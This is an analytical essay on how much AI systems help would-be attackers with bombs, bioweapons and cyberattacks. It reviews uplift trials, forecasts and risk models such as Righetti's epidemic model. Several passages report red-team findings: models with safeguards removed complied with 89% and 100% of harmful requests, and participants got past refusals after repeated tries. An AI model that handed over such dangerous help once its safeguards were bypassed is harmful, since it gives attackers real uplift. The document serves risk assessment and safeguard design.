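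A plan is also only part of an attack. GAO's investigators did not build a bomb, and Tech Against Terrorism graded answers without checking whether anyone could carry them out. The tests show that help is available, so they are evidence about how likely an attacker is to get a useful answer, but not about how many people would ask.

However, the tests and the record of plots together support the scarcity argument. Hundreds of millions of people have had access to usable help with conventional attacks, and analysts know of a few dozen who used it for violence. Even if the true number is ten times higher, the great majority of people with access never tried. The inference is much weaker for biological weapons, because developers guard that information more closely and a plan is a smaller part of the work.

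### Did the help change anything?

A suspect's chatbot history proves that the suspect asked, but not that the answer was useful, that the suspect followed it, or that a search engine would have done worse. The Las Vegas bomber, for example, used ChatGPT, but he was a decorated soldier in the US Army's Special Forces and may have needed little help from it.

Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, thought the gains from AI "may be incremental rather than dramatic" and would probably matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. CSIS likewise expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The cases so far fit gradual gains. They fit less well with Hall's view that lone attackers would benefit more, because the clearest reports of practical benefit come from Boko Haram, an organised group. But benefits to lone attackers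 may be harder to document, because many of them die in the attack, whereas a researcher can interview 27 former members of an armed group.

Comparing plots over time would give better evidence. If AI makes bombs much easier to build, attackers should carry out a larger share of explosives plots than the 26% in START's data, or more plotters should choose explosives. A flat trend would not rule out an effect, because police can also get better at stopping plots. But a clear rise would be more informative than another list of suspects who used ChatGPT.

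The record probably overstates how strongly AI users prefer simple means. Someone who asks a commercial chatbot about bombs from a personal account leaves evidence with the company and perhaps on their phone. People that careless may also be the least likely to finish a complicated weapon. Anthropic makes a similar point about biology, where it regards openly stated malice as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. A more careful attacker could run a model on a private computer, where no developer would see the questions. In tests by Tech Against Terrorism, two freely available models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If people capable of complex attacks tend to use such models, they are missing from the record partly because they are less likely to be caught.

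Most of the record also involves models less capable than today's. Boko Haram's training ran from 2023 to 2025, GAO ran its tests in spring 2026, and the bird flu researcher used models that could not do expert-level biology. Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about its newest models based on the evidence. If past attackers avoided difficult weapons because chatbots couldn't help them enough, their choices are a poor guide to what similar people would do with a more capable system.

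## How much does AI help the people who might try?

An uplift trial randomly assigns volunteers to work with an AI system or with only the internet, and both groups attempt the same task. The groups should be similar in other ways, so a large difference in their results probably comes from AI. The trial measures how AI changes the chance of success for someone who tries, but not how many people would try.

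Researchers can report AI's effect on success rates as a ratio or a difference, and the two can leave opposite impressions. If AI raises a success rate from 1% to 3%, the rate triples, but only two more people in 100 succeed. If it raises a rate from 40% to 60%, the rate is only 1.5 times as high, but 20 more people in 100 succeed.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of laboratory work so far. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences.

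The tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could repeat a task as often as they liked. They had to find methods without instruction and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The other 76 participants had only the internet.

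Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

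The AI group did better on parts of the work. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of the DNA task.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from reducing success by about a quarter to raising a 5% chance of success to about 13%. They also estimated an 85% probability that AI helps at least a little. Amodei estimated that Anthropic's models were doubling or tripling the likelihood of success by mid-2025. The trial's interval includes a doubling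 but not a tripling, though Amodei was not writing only about laboratory work.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for better models, more practised users or a longer project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what the best AI systems could do.

### Bad advice or a lack of practice?

Many people took the result as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked. Some of the participants' feedback is consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. Participants also didn't always get the most out of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

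*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis of the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, points to another cause. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in that group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested both right and wrong items, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

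The success rate for the hands-on part is 21% if 12 of 56 well-prepared people succeed, and 41% if 12 of 29 do. At the higher rate, correct advice for all 60 would have produced about 25 successes rather than 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, a computer can do the work of choosing materials, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes that misled participants.

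Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to stop attackers, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing results partly support this. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The DNA and virus tasks were harder than expected, so inexperience seems to be a weak barrier at some steps and a strong one at others.

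A smaller laboratory trial had a more favourable result for AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. None had done such work before. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show how either group would have done without that help. In early tests with a different version of ChatGPT, the model's instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have.

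#### Larger effects at a computer

AI helped novices much more with answering questions than with handling cells. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

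*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, notes that novices with AI still got most answers wrong, as their accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%. That is a fair warning about the multiple, but the questions were hard for everybody. Experts score about 22% on one of the tests, on virology, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests. The comparison with experts is also limited, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. It doesn't show that AI makes a novice as good as an expert who also has it.

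The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. People evidently fail to use some of a model's ability when they ask the wrong question or reject a good answer. This gap could shrink as people get used to AI, or as AI systems do more of the task themselves.

Professional scientists have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it with experiments. A test score is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI improves an attacker's chances, unless the attack happens entirely at a computer.

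### What has changed since mid-2025?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the much stronger models of 2026. Righetti (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. A team of four had spent more than a year preparing the trial.

Developers run faster tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial for Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists wrote plans for complex virology work, without carrying them out. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to ruin the work, according to *Section 2*. The average was 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Since the older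 model did better than its successor, some of the variation between models probably comes from chance or differences between participants.

A single critical failure can ruin a project, so a fall from 6.6 to 4.3 critical failures might not raise the success rate at all, but the next few improvements could raise it sharply. If each error had an independent 50% chance of being caught and fixed during the work, a plan with six errors would succeed about 2% of the time, one with four about 6%, and one with a single error half the time.

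By June, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but was less sure of this than with earlier models. It also thinks Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift in biology, which is why the public version has safeguards. Anthropic based these judgements on tests and expert opinion, and no trial has yet checked them against what people achieve in a laboratory.

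A pilot outside biology suggests how fast AI help is improving. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to make a computer program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Both models are newer than almost everything the Cambridge participants had. But the task was done entirely on a computer, and AI has helped most with that kind of work all along.

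### Forecasters expected more

Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The table gives the median forecast for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

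| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their estimates were the least accurate. This may be because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn, although 17 virologists and one trial are too few to be sure. If experts do forget this, threat models that rely on their judgement will overestimate what novices can do, with or without AI.

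The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the trial results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a stronger effect, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. The median risk estimate in that case was 0.7%. Novices would be five times as likely to succeed, but the risk would only about double. The forecasters apparently think much of the risk depends little on how many novices can do laboratory work, since some of it comes from accidents and from experts. They may also doubt that many of the novices who gained the ability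 would attack anyone.

The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis showed how often bad advice had held people back, and the forecasts now look low. Parry and colleagues mention that AI's test scores have tended to improve faster than forecasters expect.

### Experts or novices?

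Most trials recruit novices, and some researchers think this is the wrong group. An expert knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lack the knowledge to notice when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that experts in neighbouring subjects may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist had such a gap, as he had trained on viruses and struggled with bacteria.

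If experts benefit first, trials with novices will reveal the risk late. By the time an untrained person can finish the work with AI, people with partial training may have been able to do so for a year or more. A developer that waited for a large effect on novices before adding safeguards would already have helped the people most likely to succeed.

People who worry more about novices reply that there are far more of them, and that the few experts may be less inclined to kill. Novices also have more to learn from AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of cyberattack skills among 157 people with different levels of expertise. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical backgrounds.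 Most of the results were not statistically significant, though, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

The number of extra successful attacks depends on how many people in each group try and how many percentage points AI adds to their chance of success. Righetti's rates imply that America's 20 million science graduates would make about seven times as many attempts at an epidemic weapon as its 300,000 biology PhDs. Suppose AI raises the PhDs' chance of success from 10% to 20% and the graduates' chance from 0.1% to 0.3%. Although the graduates' chance triples, the PhDs account for almost nine in ten of the extra successes. If AI instead raises the graduates' chance to 3%, the graduates account for about two-thirds.

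Whether experts or novices matter more can therefore change as models improve. Experts matter more while novices' chances of success stay close to zero, but novices' greater numbers begin to matter once AI can take an ordinary graduate through the whole project. The Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models were far from that point. But Righetti's rates are uncertain by a factor of a hundred, so the point at which novices overtake experts is also uncertain.

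The distinction may be getting less useful. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) explains that researchers used to expect chatbots to help novices and specialised biological AI tools to help experts. But coding agents could help people modify or build the specialised tools, so a person with modest training might get some of the benefits that once went only to experts.

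Testing this will be difficult. Experts are scarcer than novices and differ more from one another, which can hide the effect of AI. Righetti also points out that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. A trial that helped experts design something dangerous would need strict oversight.

### Volunteers are not attackers

The Cambridge participants were paid by the hour, worked openly, and had no reason to fear the police. Active Site gave them a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, often while hiding them from colleagues, suppliers and family. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. The nine people who completed the core tasks were therefore still far from able to make a weapon alone.

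The trial also made the work harder than it might be for an attacker, because participants could not email anyone, post questions in forums or study at home. A determined person could do all three, perhaps with a false story about why they needed help. Someone who has decided to make a weapon may also be more motivated than a student with a summer job, and a few very able people could succeed even if the average person fails.

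Trial participants and attackers also differ in persistence. In the trial, 84% of participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, whereas Righetti estimates that only half of the attackers who put in one month would last for two. But the trial ended after eight weeks, and the rare attacker who continues for a year would have time to recover from many failures.

These differences make the success rates of 5% and 7% nearly useless as estimates for attackers. The ratio between the groups may carry over better. If only one attacker in ten could get the materials, the success rate would fall tenfold with or without AI, and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio would change if AI also helped people get materials, or if attackers, unlike the volunteers, avoided AI because they feared that the company would report them.

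The trials also differed in their safeguards. The Cambridge trial ran with the filters switched off. In the cyber trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those who did needed at least three more tries to get an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Those models were from 2025, and attackers may now face stronger filters on commercial products, or none on a model they run themselves.

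The trials also give mixed hints about whether AI would keep attackers going. In the Cambridge trial, people with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Someone might start a project because of AI's reputation and give up after finding out how much work remains. But AI also got more people started on the tasks. In the cyber trial, it helped novices most with the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues think may have motivated them to continue. If attackers respond the same way, AI would increase the number who finish partly by stopping them from giving up early, and a trial that pays people to stay would miss much of that effect.

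## How can attacker numbers be built into a risk estimate?

To turn the results of an uplift trial into a yearly risk, a modeller needs to know how many people would try, how long they would keep trying and how much damage a success would do. Righetti combines these quantities in a model of epidemic terrorism by lone actors, who here include groups of up to five people. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model has six factors:

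*expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

The number of capable people is the product of three factors. The first is the number of people with enough money to equip a laboratory. The second, laboratory success, is the share of them who could make a virus about as difficult to make as influenza if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. The third, operational success, is the share of those who could also obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and avoid the police.

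Righetti then imagines an AI system that, in a three-month trial, raises the share of science graduates who can make such a virus by ten percentage points. The system also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges finds satisfactory. The scenario leaves out safeguards. The Active Site trial found nothing close to a ten-point rise with mid-2025 models.

The table gives the inputs for three groups of people worldwide. Arrows point from baseline values to values in the AI scenario, and the last two rows are products of the rows above them.

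| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent rate (per million a year) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable people | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| Successful attacks per 1,000 years | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.3 → 10.4 |

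A successful attack here means that someone makes and releases a virus. Righetti puts the chance that the virus then causes an epidemic at 20%, and the average death toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million. (The summary tables in Righetti's report describe the operational figures as the share of people "caught or otherwise stopped", which reverses their meaning.) Righetti keeps operational success the same in the AI scenario, assuming that AI's help with planning offsets the lower talent of people who could do the laboratory work only with AI.

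Since every input is uncertain, Righetti gives each a range and runs 100,000 simulations that draw values from those ranges. The median number of capable people rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the median chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05% a year. Multiplying the single values in the table gives slightly different results: 97,500 and 1.13 million capable people, and yearly chances of 0.15% and 1.13%. The ranges have long upper tails, so the median simulated total differs from the total calculated from the middle values.

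### Why the risk rises less than the number of capable people

In the baseline, PhDs are a fifth of the capable people but account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks, because their intent rate is much higher. In the AI scenario, they are 3% of the capable people. Nearly all the newly capable people come from groups with lower intent rates, so the average rate among capable people falls from 0.079 to 0.050 per million. There are 11.6 times as many capable people, but the average rate is 63% of what it was, so the risk is 7.4 times as high.

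The average falls even though Righetti doubles the intent rates for people without a PhD, reasoning that more of them would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. That doubling is a guess, and it makes a large difference to the result. The next table repeats the calculation with other intent rates and keeps all other inputs the same.

| Intent rates | Yearly chance, baseline | Yearly chance, AI scenario | Multiple |
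|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's, doubling for non-PhDs | 0.15% | 1.13% | 7.4 |
| The same, but AI doesn't change them | 0.15% | 0.68% | 4.4 |
| The same, but AI raises non-PhD rates tenfold | 0.15% | 4.7% | 31 |
| Non-PhD rates a tenth of Righetti's throughout | 0.12% | 0.28% | 2.3 |
| PhDs start at the graduates' rate, doubling for non-PhDs | 0.05% | 0.92% | 19 |
| One in a billion for everyone | 0.002% | 0.023% | 11.6 |

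The last row uses the average rate from the appendix of Righetti's report. At that rate, AI multiplies the risk by more than it does in the main estimate, but the resulting risk is only about a seventh of the main estimate's baseline. Reporting only the multiple would make this look like one of the more alarming cases.

The row in which PhDs are no more inclined to attack than other graduates has some support among reviewers. Righetti asked 11 reviewers to make their own estimates with the model. Four argued that technically trained people are less likely to become extremists, while two argued the opposite. If the four are right, today's risk is lower than Righetti estimates, but AI increases it by a larger factor because so much of the new ability goes to people at least as inclined to attack as those who already had it.

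### How long would an attacker keep trying?

The laboratory success rates depend on persistence. On Righetti's curve, about 32% of the people who work for a month continue to three months, 16% to six and 8% to twelve. As a check, Righetti compared the curve with data on clinical diets and New Year's resolutions, which people abandon more slowly.

The specialists and superforecasters in Righetti's survey also estimated a science graduate's chance of making the virus. Their median estimates were 0.8% after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining these estimates with the curve gives the overall success rate.

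| How long the attacker lasts | Share of attackers | Chance of success | Successes per 10,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 68% | close to zero | close to zero |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 13 |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 28 |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 56 |

The total is 97 per 10,000, or about 1%, which matches the model's figure for graduates. More than half of the successes come from the few who last a year. Even if AI made all of them succeed, the overall rate would reach only about 8%. To reach the 11% in the AI scenario, AI would also have to help people who give up much sooner.

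That requires a large speedup. On this curve, if a project takes a tenth as long, ten times as many people last to the end. An AI system that helped only by saving time would have to compress a year's work into about a month to raise the success rate from 1% to 11%.

Righetti illustrates the effect with ten attackers. Eight quit after one month and two continue for three. One month allows one try, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three tries, with a 50% chance overall. The ten would produce 1.8 successes on average. If AI let everyone fit three tries into the first month, they would average five, and the whole gain would come from the eight who quit early.

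The AI scenario seems inconsistent with this reasoning. It adds the ten-point gain from a three-month trial to the success rate of all attackers, although only about a third of them would work for three months. If we instead add ten points to the chance of success in each of the last three rows, the overall rate for graduates rises to about 4%, and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 0.7% rather than 1.1%. The 1.1% figure could still be right if AI raised the chance of success in longer projects by more than ten points, or if it kept people from giving up.

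### How many people are capable today?

Estimates differ even on how many people already have the ability. Olvera consulted two specialists about the United States, and their figures differed by a factor of at least 85 because they narrowed down the population in different ways.

Matt Sharkey began with about 100,000 life-science faculty and doctoral students. He removed those without the basic skills or the equipment, then assumed that about a third of the rest would work out the method from published research. That left 6,000 to 10,000 people, not counting the private sector. Michael Montague began with a larger group, 400,000 to 700,000, that included technicians and people in industry. He assumed that one in ten knows how to do the last stage of the work, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in 100 has unsupervised access for a project lasting several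 hundred days. Together these assumptions leave one person in 10,000, or 40 to 70 people.

Montague's figure is probably too low because it multiplies the three fractions as if they were independent. People who know how to do the last stage probably tend to work in laboratories equipped for it. If all of them did, the count would be ten times higher, but still fewer than a thousand people.

The filters also limit what AI can change. An AI system might teach people the last stage, but it can't give them a laboratory where their work won't be questioned. If it taught everyone in Montague's starting group, the count would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700, but no further. In Sharkey's calculation, an AI system that explained the method to everybody would triple the count, to roughly 20,000 or 30,000. Whether AI creates hundreds or tens of thousands of capable Americans therefore depends on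 which obstacles exist now, and testing the AI system can't show which ones do.

Righetti's baseline is closer to Sharkey's. About a quarter of the 89,000 capable people, or some 22,000, would be American, which is more than 300 times Montague's estimate. One reason for the difference is that Righetti includes people who would buy their own equipment, for $10,000 to $100,000, while the other two count people with access to an existing laboratory. If Montague is right that only about 200 people in the world are capable, then even at the PhDs' intent rate we would expect one successful attack every 17,000 years, and a shortage of skill would be enough to explain why none has happened.

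### Are skilled people more likely to try, or less?

A model that multiplies an average success rate by an average intent rate assumes that skill and intent are unrelated, and this assumption can greatly affect the estimate. At Righetti's rate, the world's 20 million science graduates make 0.6 serious attempts a year. If 1% of graduates can do the laboratory work, and those who try are typical graduates, someone succeeds in the laboratory about once in 170 years. If all the attempts come from the capable 1%, someone succeeds about every 20 months. If capable people never try, nobody succeeds. The average success rate and the average intent rate are the same in all three cases.

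Righetti partly addresses the problem by separating PhDs from graduates and everyone else. But each group still contains very different people, and the model treats skill and intent as unrelated within each group. Attackers may be more skilled than the rest of their group if people who expect to fail don't start, or less skilled if talented people have more to lose. Nobody has enough cases to tell which effect is stronger.

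A similar connection exists between laboratory and operational success. People who manage the laboratory work are probably unusually capable or determined, so they should also be better than average at the rest. The second probability should therefore be conditional on the first:

*chance of both = chance of laboratory success × chance of operational success among those who succeed in the laboratory*

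Righetti warned the reviewers that people who multiply a long chain of probabilities often forget this and get a result that is too low. One reviewer objected that a good scientist may be terrible at keeping a plot secret, and another thought the two kinds of success were too closely linked to separate. Righetti's own adjustment is unclear, because he describes raising the operational rate for novices from about 20% to 50%, but the model uses 26%. If the model used 50% for everyone without a PhD, the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be almost 2% a year.

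AI could also change skill and intent together. Righetti tested this by varying the figures for science graduates. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when their laboratory success rate was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when their intent rate was raised to one per million with skill unchanged. With both changes, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. A capability test can detect only the change in skill, so a developer who relies on it could miss most of the increase.

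An attacker's skill may also affect how many people an attack kills. In the model, an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, whoever causes it. One reviewer expected a molecular biologist to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as a science graduate, and others made similar points. If an attack by a PhD is 100 times as deadly as one by anyone else, the AI scenario only doubles expected deaths. The hundreds of thousands of newly capable graduates add little to the total, because PhDs cause almost all the deaths and AI doubles their success rate.

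### When a rare catastrophe determines the average

Righetti estimates the death toll of a deliberate epidemic from natural ones, because there is no deliberate one to learn from. Most of the historical sources and forecasts imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster, which is the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

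Suppose an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 1 million and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is 1.4 million deaths, and the least likely outcome accounts for 1 million of them. In a similar example for the reviewers, Righetti shows how easily a modeller can get such an average wrong. A smooth curve concentrated on the more likely outcomes gives an average of 0.4 million. A wider curve gives 2.7 million because it includes a 1% chance of 100 million deaths that the modeller didn't intend. Capping the wider curve at 10 million deaths lowers the average to 1.7 million.

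The opposite mistake is to leave out the worst outcomes. Righetti's headline figures are 2,000 expected deaths a year in the baseline and 14,000 in the AI scenario, but these are medians of the simulations, so they don't reflect how high the worst simulations go. Multiplying the baseline chance of 0.15% by the average toll of 2.5 million gives about 3,750 deaths a year, and the mean of the baseline simulations is probably higher than that. Those simulations mostly fall between 146 and 35,000 deaths a year, and if they are roughly lognormal, their mean is around 9,000. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally want the mean, which on this estimate is more than four times the baseline headline figure.

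But that mean depends heavily on the few simulations in which every uncertain input is high. If we widen the range for the intent rate without moving its middle, the median hardly changes but the mean rises, so an estimate can become more alarming simply because the modeller is less sure. A modeller can show this by reporting both the median and the mean, along with how much of the mean comes from the worst 1% of simulations.

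A second AI scenario, in which AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, shows the same effect. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because Righetti raises the average toll to 10 million and extends its range to 100 million.

### Do other forecasters agree?

The 11 reviewers, six specialists and five superforecasters, read a draft of the analysis, entered their own ranges for each factor, and could then replace the model's answer with their own final judgement. In a separate survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked the 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters mentioned earlier about similar risks without showing them Righetti's figures. The table gives the median yearly chance of an epidemic.

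| Who estimated | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The six specialists among them | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey | 0.3% | about 2% |

The survey's figures also include epidemics that start with a laboratory accident, which may be why they are higher. The six specialists expected AI to have less effect than Righetti did. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold, and their risk estimate tripled.

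The closeness of the medians is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers before giving their own and several inputs to the model came from the survey. Righetti did not know the survey's overall risk estimate beforehand, so that comparison is somewhat more independent. There was also deep disagreement that the medians don't show. For some factors, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. When the survey asked whether an already known virus could cause an epidemic, the answers clustered at two extremes, so the median was not close to either group.

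The reviewers disagreed more on questions that were further from things people can count. Their typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

### Models of cyberattacks and safeguards

Cybercrime has many more past cases. In a project of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues built nine models covering attackers from amateurs to states. For each kind of attack, they first estimated the yearly damage with little or no use of AI. They then estimated how the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage would change as AI systems solved harder problems in two standard tests of hacking skill.

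In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. No single factor dominated, so a large total increase can come from several modest ones. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold. A modeller who held the number of attackers and attempts constant would find only a 2.25-fold rise.

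Most of these estimates came from language models simulating experts, because human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of increases in quantities such as the number of attackers were often smaller, and their answers expressed more certainty. The models' estimates are therefore least reliable for the attacker terms, where the human experts also disagreed most. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

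Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a model to judge whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their model concerns novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The risk is:

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

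Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage per success. The chance that someone succeeds after investing time *t* is *p(t)*, and *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates *R* with and without the AI system, and the difference is the uplift. (The paper's formula for the case without AI contains the success rate with AI, apparently a misprint.)

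The risk model represents safeguards as lost time for attackers. The developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and measures how long each harmful request takes. In the risk model, attackers make the same progress as people with an unrestricted AI model, but later, and some give up in the meantime.

Righetti's persistence curve can serve as *f(t)* in an example. Suppose a weapon takes 24 months to make without AI, six with an unrestricted model and 12 with a safeguarded one, and everyone who lasts long enough succeeds. Out of 100 attackers who put in a first month, about four succeed without AI, 17 with the unrestricted model and eight with the safeguarded one. The safeguards remove about two-thirds of the uplift, even though every attacker could eventually get past them.

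This result assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, as Clymer and colleagues state. If news of what AI can do doubled the attempts to 200, the safeguarded model would lead to 17 successes, as many as the unrestricted model in the first calculation. The risk model also assumes that AI affects the risk only by saving time, so it leaves out any effect on how long people persist or which weapon they choose. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they argue that a developer can make all of them cautious, for example by entering a higher number of attempts. They describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

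### Should anyone put numbers on terrorism?

Some critics think that quantitative risk assessment, which engineers developed for machines, doesn't suit terrorism because attackers, unlike machines, can change their plans in response to defences. The two analyses of nuclear terrorism that Righetti mentions, by Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. If the result depends so much on who chooses the numbers, it may be only a personal opinion that looks like a measurement.

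Experience can't settle such disagreements quickly either. The probability of ten years without an epidemic attack is about 98.5% if the yearly chance of one is 0.15%, and about 90% if it is 1.05%. A decade without an attack would hardly help anyone decide between the two figures, and AI systems would have changed many times by then.

Righetti replies that people who refuse to use numbers still have to make decisions, and that their assumptions are harder to see. Terrorism specialists have published many predictions that are too vague to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues add that specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. Researchers on both sides recommend keeping models simple, explaining the reasoning behind each number, and including experts who disagree. Some prefer a "semi-quantitative" approach, in which the numbers accompany a written analysis instead of replacing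 it.

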